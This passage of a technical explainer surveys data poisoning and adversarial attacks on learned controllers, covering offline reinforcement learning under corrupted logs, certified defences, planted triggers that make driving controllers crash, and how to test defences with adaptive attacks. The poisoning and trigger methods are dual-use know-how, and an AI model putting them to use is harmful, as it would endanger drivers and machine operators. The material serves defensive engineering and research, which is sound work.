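Engineers may be able to reduce the loss in clean-task performance by using bigger models, and the large vision transformer is the best evidence for this. Lechner and colleagues also cite a theorem that fitting n examples with d input values each, smoothly enough to be robust, takes at least about nd parameters. By that estimate, their larger driving network, with 7.7 million parameters and 23,040 values per image, was big enough for only about 330 images. Real images probably vary in far fewer than 23,040 ways, so the true requirement may be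 lower.

If the theorem holds in practice, more data alone won't prevent the loss of accuracy on clean tasks, because each extra example requires more parameters. The follow-up cites work on image classifiers in which data augmentation, which makes altered copies of the training examples, reduced this loss, but it did not test augmentation on the robot tasks. For the linear filter, Al Makdah and colleagues report that larger and more varied training data made the estimates more robust but limited their accuracy in nominal conditions. A controller trained on recordings made in rain as well as sunshine may therefore still lose some accuracy on sunny days.

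The evidence more clearly supports training with a smaller bound. On the 2021 robot, the gesture network trained at ε = 1 misread no more gestures than the ordinary one, and in the linear-quadratic example the loss of clean performance at ε = 0.1 was a fifth of the loss at ε = 1. But a smaller bound gives less protection. In the follow-up, ResNet50 trained at ε = 1 classified only 18.9% of the images correctly when an attacker could change pixels by 8 steps. A small bound makes sense if the engineer has evidence that real disturbances are small.

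Another option is to leave the network unchanged and add a runtime shield, a separate program that checks each command and replaces any that would break a safety rule. The level 1 rule for the laser scans would be easy to write this way: if three neighbouring front beams read less than 20 cm, replace any forward command with "stay". The ordinary network could then keep its performance wherever the rule did not apply. Lechner and colleagues did not test such a shield, so it is unknown whether the robot would still complete all seven scenarios. No equally simple rule could catch a misread gesture, and a shield that used the same falsified scan as the network would apply its rule to false distances.

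A shield that predicts what a command will do also needs a trustworthy model. Suppose a shield for the toy plant requires each state to be at most 90% of the size of the last. With the correct b = 1, the shield changes the poisoned command -2.4x to -2.1x, which keeps the loop stable, and it leaves commands from a gain of -0.79 or -1.2 unchanged. With the falsified b = 0.5, it predicts that -2.4x will bring the state to zero, so it lets the command through.

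### What to measure

To measure how much performance a controller has lost through adversarial training, an engineer should compare the defended and undefended controllers on the same clean tasks, in closed loop. Validation accuracy is a poor substitute. On the robot, a fall in accuracy from 98.4% to 92.8% caused no extra misread gestures, while a further fall to 71.9% caused sixteen more. The engineer should average the loss in performance over the conditions the machine will meet in service, because adversarial training did particular harm in the autumn driving runs.

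The engineer also needs the worst-case cost at a stated bound, to see how much protection came with the extra average cost. For a linear plant with a trusted model, the formulas by Lee and colleagues give this worst-case cost exactly. For a neural network, a search for attacks gives only a lower limit on it, unless the training came with a certificate.

Rare failures should be counted separately, since a controller can perform well on average and still crash occasionally. Ruling them out takes many runs. At the 95% confidence level, seven successes in seven trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 35%, and 200 successes in 200 trials with a rate of up to about 1.5%. The engineer should also record where each failure happened. If failures cluster, as the scan networks' did during forward movement, the training bound may be too strict in that region. Scattered failures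 are harder to predict and call for more runs.

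## Policies learned from logged behaviour

When a machine is too complicated for a gain fitted to a linear model, engineers often train a neural network on a log of how people or earlier controllers operated it. The trained network is a policy, which turns each state into a command, as a gain does. Each log entry is a transition, which consists of a state, the action taken in it, a reward and the next state. The reward scores the step, so a high total reward corresponds to a low control cost.

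Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, fits the policy to the recorded actions, so it rarely does better than the operators who produced them. Offline reinforcement learning is designed to improve on those operators without further experiments. It estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward expected after taking it, and the policy favours actions with high values. The estimate for a transition is r + γV, where r is the recorded reward, V is the estimated value of the recorded next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

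### What each false entry does

Suppose a good operator ran the toy plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with feedback gain K = -1.2, so the log pairs a state of 1 with a command of -1.2. Behaviour cloning recovers this gain without estimating the plant parameters a and b. If an attacker doubles the recorded commands or halves the recorded states, cloning returns K = -2.4, which makes the real loop unstable. Falsifying the recorded rewards or next states has no effect, because cloning doesn't use them.

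Offline reinforcement learning uses all four elements of each logged step: the state, action, reward and next state. Suppose the operator overreacted in state 1 and sent a command of -2.4, which moved the system to -1.2. An attacker who changes the recorded next state to 0, or raises the recorded reward, makes the bad command look as good as the best one. If the reward is a known formula, the engineer can recompute it from the states and actions. Rewards that come from human ratings can't be checked this way.

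Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, measured the damage from corrupted data on three simulated robots (a half-cheetah, a walker and a hopper). They altered one element at a time in 30% of the transitions. They searched for damaging changes to states, actions and next states on the scale of one standard deviation, and reversed the sign of rewards. They ran the trained policies without interference. The table shows average scores over the three robots, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one. EDAC and IQL are offline reinforcement learning methods. EDAC penalises actions that the log does not contain, while IQL copies the logged actions but gives more weight to those with high values.

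| Falsified element | Behaviour cloning | EDAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 22.9 | 12.4 | 34.4 |
| Actions | 11.6 | 33.4 | 31.0 |
| Rewards | 23.8 | 39.6 | 57.8 |
| Next states | 23.8 | 1.2 | 9.3 |

Poisoning lowers cloning's score only slightly, but that score is just 23.8 even on clean logs. False next states ruined both of the other methods. A false next state can make V very wrong for a state, and the error then spreads to the values of all the states that lead to it.

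### How much loss is unavoidable

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well any method could do against an attacker who inspects the log and rewrites up to a share ε of its transitions, each by any amount. Their results concern linear problems, in which the expected rewards and the transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. The simplest example is a table with one feature for each state-action pair.

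A loss of order dHε over H steps is provably unavoidable. No method can guarantee, with probability above 1/4, a smaller loss on every problem. This holds even if the attacker changes only the rewards, and even if the engineer chose which states and actions to record.

A machine with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 state-action pairs, so d = 50. A log of 10,000 transitions, spread evenly, has 200 for each pair. Rewards are 0 or 1, and the attacker may rewrite 1% of the log, or 100 transitions. The attacker uses all 100 on one poor action whose true average reward is 0.3, from 60 rewards in 200 entries. Changing 100 zeros to ones raises that average to 0.8. Another action in the same state earns 0.55, so an engineer who trusts the log picks the wrong action and loses 0.25 a step. Distrusting the log is no safer, because if it were unaltered, rejecting the action that earns 0.8 would also lose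 0.25 a step. Over 20 steps in that state, the loss is 5 out of a possible 20.

With 50 combinations, falsifying 1% of the log can reduce the reward by a quarter of its maximum. With 100, the attacker could overwrite every entry for one combination and make the data for it show anything. A longer log doesn't help, because the number of false entries grows in proportion. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) reaches a similar limit using the total amount of corruption ζ instead of the share of false entries. With n transitions, a linear problem has an unavoidable loss of order dζ/n, even if the engineer knows ζ.

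How well the log covers the possible behaviour also matters. If every combination of features occurs often enough, Zhang and colleagues can come close to the limit without knowing ε by replacing ordinary regression with a robust version. Few logs are that thorough, because operators avoid actions they believe to be bad. With poor coverage, their method requires ε as an input to lower the estimated value of actions with little evidence. The guaranteed upper bound on its loss then grows with √ε, which is 0.1 when ε is 1%.

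They also prove that a method needs to know how much of the log may be corrupted. Suppose a log contains two commands. Command 1 appears in 1% of the entries and always earns 1, while command 2 appears in the rest and earns 0.5 on average. If the log is clean, command 1 is better. But an attacker who rewrote 1% of the log could have produced the same entries even if command 1 always earns 0. A method that does well on every clean log has to choose command 1, which earns 0.5 less per step than command 2 if the log is poisoned. A method that assumes 1% corruption chooses command 2, which earns 0.5 less per step than command 1 if the log is clean.

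This resembles the proof that nobody can detect poisoning from linear control data alone, and the limitation can be overcome in a similar way. An engineer who can try command 1 a few times on the real machine will soon know which case applies. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether imitation learning must also lose more as d grows.

### Working back from poisoned rewards

An attacker with a specific aim may leave traces. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) consider an attacker who wants the engineer to adopt a particular target policy. The attacker can change every reward by any amount, but makes the smallest total change that puts the target policy ahead of every alternative by a chosen margin. As a result, the alternatives that had to be pushed down end up behind by exactly that margin.

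The engineer can use this to work out which true rewards the attacker could have started from. Suppose there is one state with two actions, whose true rewards are 1 and 0. The attacker wants the second action to appear better by 0.2, and the smallest change that does this gives rewards of 0.4 and 0.6. An engineer who knows the margin concludes that the true rewards were 0.4 + α and 0.6 - α, for some α of at least 0. The defence chooses the policy with the best worst case over all such α. That policy takes each action half the time and earns 0.5 whatever α is, while favouring the second action could earn arbitrarily little. Under the true rewards, the attacker's policy earns 0 and the best policy earns 1.

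In general the defence maximises the poisoned reward subject to linear constraints, one for each alternative exactly at the margin, and a solver can do this efficiently. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. Like worst-case fitting, the defence is designed for the worst admissible data, but here the admissible set depends on the assumption that the attacker changes the rewards no more than the attack requires, with no bound on the size of the change.

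The engineer usually doesn't know the margin and has to assume a largest plausible one. If the assumed margin is too low, the defence has no effect. In the example, an engineer who assumes at most 0.1 takes the poisoned rewards to be genuine and adopts the attacker's policy. Assuming too high a margin can reduce the reward earned when the log is clean. If the true rewards had been 0.4 and 0.6, an engineer who allowed for margins up to 0.2 would still have mixed the two actions and earned 0.5 instead of 0.6.

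On a chain of four states, the best policy scored 0.34 under the true rewards, the attacker's policy scored -0.42 and the defended policy scored 0.03. (The paper's caption appears to swap the attacker's true and poisoned scores.) The defence also beat the attacker's policy in environments with 9 and 18 states, as long as the assumed margin was high enough. These environments are tiny, and the method requires the true transition probabilities.

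The defence also relies on the attacker changing the rewards no more than necessary. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the rewards after the attack, the defence worked less well because it missed alternatives that were no longer exactly at the margin. An attacker who knew about the defence could presumably vary the margins on purpose with only slightly larger changes to the rewards. Banihashem and colleagues leave such attackers to future work.

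### Robust losses and value estimates

Yang and colleagues make no assumption about the attacker's aim. They start from IQL, which held up better than most methods in their tests, and make three changes to produce robust IQL (RIQL).

The first change is to rescale every component of the state to the same average and spread, so that components with large values don't dominate. The second is to replace the squared error with the Huber loss, which limits the effect of the wildly wrong value targets that false next states produce. The Huber loss squares small gaps between the target and the current estimate but counts large ones in proportion to their size, as the absolute-error estimators for linear systems do.

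The third change is in how the method combines value estimates. Standard IQL trains two and uses the lower, which tends to reduce the influence of corrupted entries because the estimates disagree about them. But when the log contains false next states, always using the lower estimate pushes the values down without limit. RIQL trains more estimates and uses a low quantile of them. This keeps the values stable, and entries on which the estimates disagree still get less weight when the policy copies the log. When Yang and colleagues removed the changes one at a time, removing the Huber loss reduced performance the most.

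Under the attacks in the table above, RIQL averaged 52.2 with false states, 53.8 with false actions, 65.0 with false rewards and 54.0 with false next states. Ordinary IQL averaged 9.3 with false next states. Overall, RIQL lost 22% of its clean score and IQL lost 46%. The clean scores, calculated from the published percentages, are roughly 72 for RIQL, 62 for IQL and 75 for EDAC, so the robust changes don't seem to lower performance much on clean logs.

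These results are good for a log in which 30% of the entries are false, but they are averages over four training runs, which in some settings varied widely. On the walker with false next states, RIQL scored 60.6 with a spread of 21.8. On the hopper with false states, it scored 50.8, while CQL, another pessimistic method, scored 78.0. The attack used value functions trained in advance, so it was apparently not adapted to RIQL. An adaptive attacker might prefer many moderate errors, which the Huber loss still squares, over a few large ones, which it discounts.

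Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward that IQL loses. Its corruption term is proportional to √(ζ/N), where N is the number of transitions and ζ is their total corruption. The term shrinks as the log grows only if ζ grows more slowly than N, and an attacker can prevent that by altering a fixed share of the transitions. The bound is also very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the corruption term exceeds the largest possible loss unless ζ/N is below about 0.000025, so the case for RIQL depends on the experiments.

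### Certificates from voting and from noise

The certificates available for learned policies cover their actions or their total reward. COPA (Wu et al., 2022) certifies actions by voting. The engineer divides the recorded runs, or trajectories, into groups and trains a separate policy on each group. The policies then vote on every action. If 40 of 50 policies choose "left" and 10 choose "right", an attacker who alters 14 trajectories can change at most 14 votes, so "left" still wins by 26 to 24 at worst.

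COPA also certifies the total reward by searching the tree of all runs that could follow if the attacker controlled the uncertain votes. The tree grows exponentially, and the search works only if the actions come from a fixed list and the environment has no randomness. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the search had to stop after 400 of 2,000 steps in the Atari game Freeway and after 75 of 600 in Breakout.

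Their own method adds random noise to every update during training, using techniques from differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop a trained model from revealing individual records. The noise ensures that changing a few entries can't change the probability of any outcome by much. If D is the clean log, D̃ a poisoned one and S any set of policies, then

P(training on D̃ gives a policy in S) ≤ e^η · P(training on D gives a policy in S) + δ.

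Here η grows with the number of altered entries and shrinks with the amount of noise, and δ is a small allowance. If the total reward lies between 0 and b, it follows that

average reward after training on D̃ ≥ e^(-η) · (average reward after training on D - bδ).

With η = 0.69 and a negligible δ, poisoning can at most halve the average reward. The guarantee also holds with D and D̃ exchanged. So if a policy learned from a log that may be poisoned has a measured average reward of 16 on the real system, the clean log would have given at most about 32.

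Liu and colleagues trained 50 policies for each setting. The table shows their results with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method. The last column gives the number of altered trajectories that leave the policy's action unchanged, averaged over the steps of the game.

| Game | Training | Reward on clean log | Loss | Altered trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No defence | 20.1 | | |
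| Freeway | Noise 1 | 16.9 | 16% | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise 2 | 16.6 | 17% | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise 3 | 16.0 | 20% | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 18% | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No defence | 385.4 | | |
| Breakout | Noise 1 | 366.6 | 5% | 3.2 |
| Breakout | Noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 17% | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise 2 | 268.4 | 30% | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 15% | 6.6 |

At a similar loss of clean reward, noise tolerates almost six times as many altered trajectories as COPA in Freeway, but only slightly more in Breakout. The loss also depends on the learning method. With C51, an alternative to DQN, the highest noise level cut the clean reward in Breakout from 389.3 to 102.7. On the half-cheetah, where actions are continuous and COPA doesn't apply, the three noise levels reduced the clean reward by 6%, 10% and 14%.

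Liu and colleagues certify that the total reward drops by at most 50% when up to 7.17% of the trajectories are altered in Freeway and up to 2.05% in Breakout. They give COPA's figures as 0.008% and 0.0075%, but 0.008% of the 976 trajectories in their Freeway log is less than one trajectory. The COPA figures presumably refer to a different log, so the comparison is doubtful.

The 7.17% is about 70 trajectories, and it applies to an attacker who rewrites those completely and leaves the others alone. An attacker who changes single transitions throughout the log could affect far more than 70 trajectories. Against that attacker, the method tolerates about ten times as many altered transitions as trajectories for the same guarantee, or around 700 out of 2 million (0.035%).

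### Certified rewards and stable loops

Neither certificate implies a stable closed loop. The reward certificate covers the average reward over training runs as well as over games. If half of the trained policies crashed immediately and the other half played perfectly, the average would still meet a 50% guarantee, but the engineer installs only one policy or one vote among them.

A finite run can also hide instability. Suppose a policy for the toy plant earns a reward of 1 for every step on which the state stays between -10 and 10. With K = -2.21, the state grows by 1% a step, so a state that starts at 1 takes 232 steps to leave that range. This unstable controller therefore earns the maximum reward in a 200-step test.

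Certified actions are stronger in one respect, because they guarantee that the poisoned policy matches the clean one in each certified state. But the clean policy may itself be unstable, and the certificate rarely covers every step. Liu and colleagues call the share of steps with a certified action the "stability ratio", but it does not measure closed-loop stability. One uncertified step can be enough to lose control. Suppose the toy plant accepts only the commands -1, 0 and 1, and its state is 4.5. The right command, -1, brings it to 4.4. If poisoning changes that single command to 1, the state becomes 6.4. It then keeps growing even if every later action matches the clean policy, because even the strongest correction takes it to 6.68 on the next step.

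The robust designs described earlier directly certify the stability of a linear controller, but the neural policies in these experiments have no comparable protection against a poisoned log.

### Driving controllers with a hidden trigger

A stable controller can still be unsafe. With K = -2.15 the toy plant is stable, but a disturbance that alternates between 0.1 and -0.1 builds up to swings of 2 in either direction. With K = -1.2 the swings stay at 0.1. An attacker can plant such a weakness by poisoning the data, then exploit it with a perturbation during operation.

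*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes attacks on driving controllers. It cites earlier attacks that hid triggers in deep reinforcement learning policies, including one that made a traffic controller cause congestion when triggered, but its own targets are simpler. The attacker poisons the recordings from which an engineer computes a PID controller by VRFT or a linear-quadratic gain by the direct method. The results therefore don't show how a policy learned by offline reinforcement learning or imitation would behave.

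The attacker tries to maximise the closed loop's largest amplification of any regular oscillation. To keep the attack hidden, the attacker changes no entry in the recorded data by more than ε, alters only a chosen share of the entries, and keeps the loop stable. For a lane-keeping controller, altering 10% of the entries by up to 0.1% of the largest recorded value raised the peak amplification from 1 to 2.5.

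The attacker triggers the weakness in adaptive cruise control by driving ahead of the victim and repeatedly slowing down and speeding up at the right frequency. In one simulated example, each cycle took about 11 seconds. An uninvolved car between the two passed the oscillation on to the victim, which hit that car while the attacker drove away. When the attacker accelerated by at most 3 m/s², a third of the attempts against the PID controller and 78% of those against the linear-quadratic controller ended in a crash. With 3.5 to 5 m/s², every attempt succeeded. In lane keeping, patches on the road pushed the victim across the lane boundary by 62% of its width with the PID controller and 43% with the linear-quadratic one. The same manoeuvres and patches caused no crashes or lane departures with clean controllers. The attack also worked on small robotic cars, although there were few trials.

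Burbano and colleagues tested two defences. The first was regularisation, for which they tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 100 and reported the lowest peak amplification:

| Controller | Peak amplification, poisoned | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Cruise control, linear-quadratic | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Lane keeping, linear-quadratic | 1.9 | 1.0 |

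No penalty helped the linear-quadratic cruise controller, because the penalty favours the least-squares design, which can amplify the trigger when the data are poisoned.

The second defence, which applies only to linear-quadratic controllers, is a robust design of the kind Kaminaga and Sasahara developed. It minimises the cost on the recorded data while keeping the amplification below a set level for every alteration within ε. With this design, the cruise controller's response after poisoning stayed close to its unattacked response, and the attacker caused no crashes in several simulations. The limit on amplification is more useful here than a guarantee of stability alone, because the attack never makes the loop unstable.

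The reward measurements used for learned policies would also fail to detect a trigger. Yang and colleagues tested RIQL in clean environments, and the reward certificate covers only runs in which nobody interferes with the machine. A policy could do well on both and still have a weakness that appears only when another driver knows how to provoke it.

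## Testing a defended controller

The hidden trigger in the driving controllers left every loop stable, so a test that counted only unstable loops would have passed them. An engineer has to settle what counts as harm, and what the attacker may do, before running any test. The following order works for all the defences described so far:

1. Fix the perturbation bound and the attacker's knowledge. Write down ε, how to measure it, which signals the attacker can alter, and whether the attacker knows the plant, the recording and the defence.
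2. Fit controllers with and without the defence on the same clean recordings, so that any difference in cost comes from the defence.
3. Attack the complete defended pipeline, and run a separate attack on the undefended fit.
4. Check every resulting controller for stability, on a trusted model or in contained trials.
5. Report the clean cost, the attacked cost and the infeasible cases separately.

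The pipeline in step 3 is everything between the stored file and the installed gain, including the screening, the rule that picks the penalty strength, any projection, and whatever happens if the solver finds no controller. The undefended fit matters because a defence can do harm. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found that some defences for linear regression performed worse under attack than no defence.

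The trusted model in step 4 is rarely exact, so the engineer should check the controller on a range of plants. Suppose the toy plant's b lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A gain of -2.1 is stable at b = 1, where the closed-loop number is -0.9, but unstable at b = 1.1, where it is -1.11. A contained trial then runs the real machine at low power, with an independent shutdown and the old controller ready to take over. The trial has to last long enough to reveal slow growth.

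Infeasible cases should be counted separately because the instability rate depends on whether they are included. Suppose a robust design method finds no controller for 12 of 20 attacked recordings, and two of the eight controllers it returns are unstable. The attack then destabilised 10% of all trials but 25% of the controllers an engineer could have installed. Returning no controller is safe, but it leaves the engineer without a new one, which may be all the attacker wanted. Unstable loops have infinite cost, so the engineer should report the cost under attack only for stable loops, giving both the typical and worst values.

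### Why the attack must be adaptive

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of the defence and bound only by the stated limits on the attacker. If the engineer changes the defence, testing it again requires a new attack.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed that defences that screen training data can stop existing attacks but fail against new ones. Their attacker added false examples, equal to 3% of the clean data, to the training sets of linear classifiers. The defender scored every example for how unusual it looked and discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. The researchers tried five scores, including distance from the centre of the class and distance from the nearest neighbours. None of the existing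 attacks they tested evaded these screens. Their own attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24%, and of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever screen the defender used.

They placed the false examples close together, so that each one had near neighbours and looked ordinary, and they treated the screens' thresholds as constraints on the search. In two of their three attacks, they also first chose the bad model they wanted the defender to learn, then searched for data that would lead to it. The falsified toy recording was made in the same order, by choosing the false b = 0.5 and then making up readings to fit it.

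An adaptive test can still be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences meant to protect image classifiers from false inputs during operation. Almost all of the original papers had included an adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented every defence with simpler attacks. They advise attacking the whole defence at once, trying several search methods, and maximising a quantity that tracks the attack's success. Russo and Proutiere's search would not follow the last piece of advice if used to test stability, because it maximised the fitting error.

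### When the search fails

A low attack success rate can result from a weak search as well as from a strong defence. On the spam data, an older gradient attack never raised the error above 10%, while Koh and colleagues' improved version reached more than 20% against the same screens. On images of handwritten digits, with ten times as much poison, their own search raised the error by only 7.5 percentage points, whereas an earlier attack with a specialised solver had raised it by 39. They suggest that poor step sizes or starting points may be the cause. Time also matters. One of their attacks reached 17% error on the spam data in 27 seconds, while the gradient search took 286 minutes.

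Some defences make the search harder without making the controller safer. Suppose the engineer projects the toy plant's gain onto the range from -2 to 2, and slight noise in the recording makes the clean fit return -1.25. The closed-loop number is -0.05, so gradient ascent on the spectral radius makes the gain more negative. Once the gain reaches -2, the projection holds it there, and small changes to the data no longer move it. The gradient is then zero, and the search stops at a stable loop with a spectral radius of 0.8. If the noise had made the clean gain -1.15, the search would have made the gain less negative. If ε allows the attacker to inflate the estimate of b enough, the gain then passes -0.2 and the loop becomes unstable. A test with one starting point could therefore end at either a stable loop or an unstable one.

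Geiping and colleagues found something similar with poisoned images. Building the defence into the substitute model let attackers estimate their target more accurately, but it made the optimisation so difficult that the attack got weaker. Some of the defence's apparent strength may come from this difficulty.

Besides searching from many starting points, the engineer can run several attacks and keep the worst result for each recording. If two attacks each destabilise a different five of 20 loops, the attacker can destabilise ten. The engineer can also check the search against an attack that needs no search. The uniform shift by Digge and colleagues uses a formula to produce a destabilising recording for any fit that requires apparent stability and has no hard limits on the gain. If ε is large enough to permit that recording and the search still finds no unstable loop, the search has failed.

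Research on poisoned document collections, from which language models retrieve passages, offers two more checks. The test in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) stops unless every false document gets past the first screen, so nobody can mistake a clumsy attack for an adaptive one. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), one adaptive attack seemed weaker than the ordinary attack, but it had produced no false document for 40 of its 72 targets, and those trials provide little evidence about the defence.

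### What 20 trials can show

With the stronger penalty, Sasahara's attack destabilised none, one or six loops in 20, depending on the system. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing 20 stable loops in a row is (1 - p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. Zero unstable loops therefore rule out rates above 14% at the 95% confidence level, and nothing lower. The same binomial reasoning, applied to both ends, gives the other intervals in this table:

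| Observed success rate | 95% limits from 20 trials | 95% limits from 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Up to 14% (one-sided) | Up to 3% (one-sided) |
| 5% | 0.1% to 25% | 1.6% to 11% |
| 30% | 12% to 54% | 21% to 40% |

The engineer needs 299 trials without an unstable loop to rule out instability rates above 1%. For a small system, these trials take about two hours at Sasahara's half a second per gradient and 50 steps per search, or about a day with ten starting points per trial.

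The intervals assume that the trials are independent and share one underlying success rate, so each trial needs a fresh recording. Twenty searches on one recording count as a single trial with a more thorough attack. The intervals account only for chance variation in which recordings were used. The 14% is therefore an upper limit on how often that particular search would succeed, and a better search could succeed more often.

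The intervals also don't carry over to another plant, because Sasahara's trials on each system vary the recording but keep the plant the same. Pooling the six systems gives 14 unstable loops in 120, or 12%, which describes none of them, since two had a rate of 30% and the rest 5% or less. Nor are the six a random sample of machines. Five come from a set of university teaching examples, and all have fewer than five states. Thousands more trials on the suspension would narrow its interval but would not help an engineer estimate the rate for a distillation column.

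Research on image classifiers has the same weakness. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the even easier MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Abad and colleagues tried some of the defences on harder images and against stealthier attacks, and these defences performed substantially worse than the original papers claimed.

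### Attackers who lack the recording

Sasahara also tested an attacker who knows the plant and the design method but not the exact recording. This attacker simulates the plant with random inputs from a random starting state, finds the most damaging change to the simulated recording, and applies that change to the real one. The attacker typically needed changes 10 to 100 times larger to succeed about as often as an attacker who has the real recording. In most cases these changes still did more harm than random noise.

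A similar factor appears in the toy plant. Suppose the attacker adds s to the third reading and 1.2s to the fourth, which keeps the recording consistent with a = 1.2. With the inputs 0, 1, 0, any s below about -0.45 lowers the estimate of b enough to make the loop unstable. But if the middle input had been -1, s = -0.5 would raise the estimate to 1.5, and the loop would stay stable. An attacker who doesn't know the sign of the input needs a shift of more than 5, 11 times as much, to succeed with either sign. The attacker can also guess the sign and make the small change, which succeeds if the guess is right.

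Keeping the recording secret is therefore worthwhile, but it only forces an attacker to make larger changes. If 0.01% is enough for an attacker with the recording, 0.1% to 1% may be enough for one without it, and an intruder may well be able to make changes of that size. Anyone who can alter a stored file can usually read it too, and the score-preserving attack by Tsuboi and colleagues doesn't require the whole recording.

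Keeping the method secret helps even less, and makes no difference to the uniform shift. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues designed an attack on linear regression for an undefended model, and it still got past existing defences. Koh and colleagues tested attacks against a defender whose penalty differed from the one the attacker had assumed. When the penalty was a tenth as strong as assumed, their most robust attack still produced an error of 22% against the distance screen, while the error from their gradient attack fell below 10%.

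The main result of a test should be for an attacker who knows everything. The engineer can also test an attacker without the recording, then compare the two results to see how much protection they would lose if the recording leaked.

### Signs of a misleading test

Testing a controller only against random noise reveals almost nothing about its resistance to poisoning, as Sasahara's comparison of such noise with optimised changes showed. Testing only against familiar attacks can also mislead. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, counts around fifty defences tested against small image-patch triggers, but none tested against attacks that solve the two-level problem to lower a classifier's overall accuracy while leaving the labels correct.

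Another sign of a weak test is that the engineer tuned the penalty on the same attack used for scoring. Suppose the attack has a true success rate of 15% against each of ten penalty strengths, and the engineer tries each strength on 20 separate recordings. The chance that at least one strength shows no unstable loops is about one in three. An engineer who reports only that strength will claim a perfect score for a defence that fails in about one trial in seven. Choosing the strength on one set of recordings and scoring it on another, with a fresh attack, avoids this problem. Sasahara chose the range of penalties separately for each system and reports no second set of trials, so his lowest rates may be somewhat too low.

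It is more serious to leave out how much a defence worsens the controller's performance when there is no attack. Research on backdoors has a similar gap. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences often reported too little about behaviour without an attack, chose settings in a biased way, and almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it.

An average attack success rate can also hide the worst cases. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that averaging over random targets mixes easy targets with hard ones, and recommends reporting the worst case. For a controller, the engineer could group the trials by how well the inputs excited the plant, and report the results for the worst group.

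### From results to a decision

Consider an invented case. A pump's present controller costs 1.15 times the optimum. The engineer wants to replace it with one fitted from new data, using a penalty for departing from the present gain. A second flow meter would expose any change above 1%, so ε is 1%. Before testing, the engineer requires a clean cost below 1.15, an attacked cost of at most 2, and 95% confidence that no more than 5% of attacks make the loop unstable. The attacks know the penalty, and every row uses fresh recordings:

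| Penalty | Clean cost | Unstable loops | Worst cost among stable loops | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 14 of 20 | 9.6 | Reject |
| Weak | 1.03 | 1 of 20 | 2.8 | Tighten |
| Medium | 1.08 | 0 of 59 | 1.7 | Deploy |
| Strong | 1.19 | 0 of 20 | 1.3 | Reject |

The weak penalty helps, but one unstable loop in 20 is compatible with a true rate of 25%, and the worst stable loop's cost is too high. The engineer therefore tightens the defence and tests again. The medium penalty produces no unstable loops in 59 trials, which is just enough to bring the upper limit on the true rate below 5%. With one unstable loop, the limit would have been about 8% and the medium penalty would have failed the test. The strong penalty resists the attacks but has a higher cost than the controller already in service, so there is no reason to install it.

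Tightening a parameter constraint doesn't always help, so each strength needs to be tested with its own attack. When Koh and colleagues strengthened the penalty on their classifiers, attacks against the distance screen generally caused more error, because the model could no longer fit both the genuine and the false examples.

The engineer still has to fit the final controller from the new recording, which someone may already have altered by more than 1%. Before putting the controller into service, the engineer should check the fitted gain on the trusted model and then in a contained trial. The engineer should reject a gain that fails either check, even if the method did well in the table.
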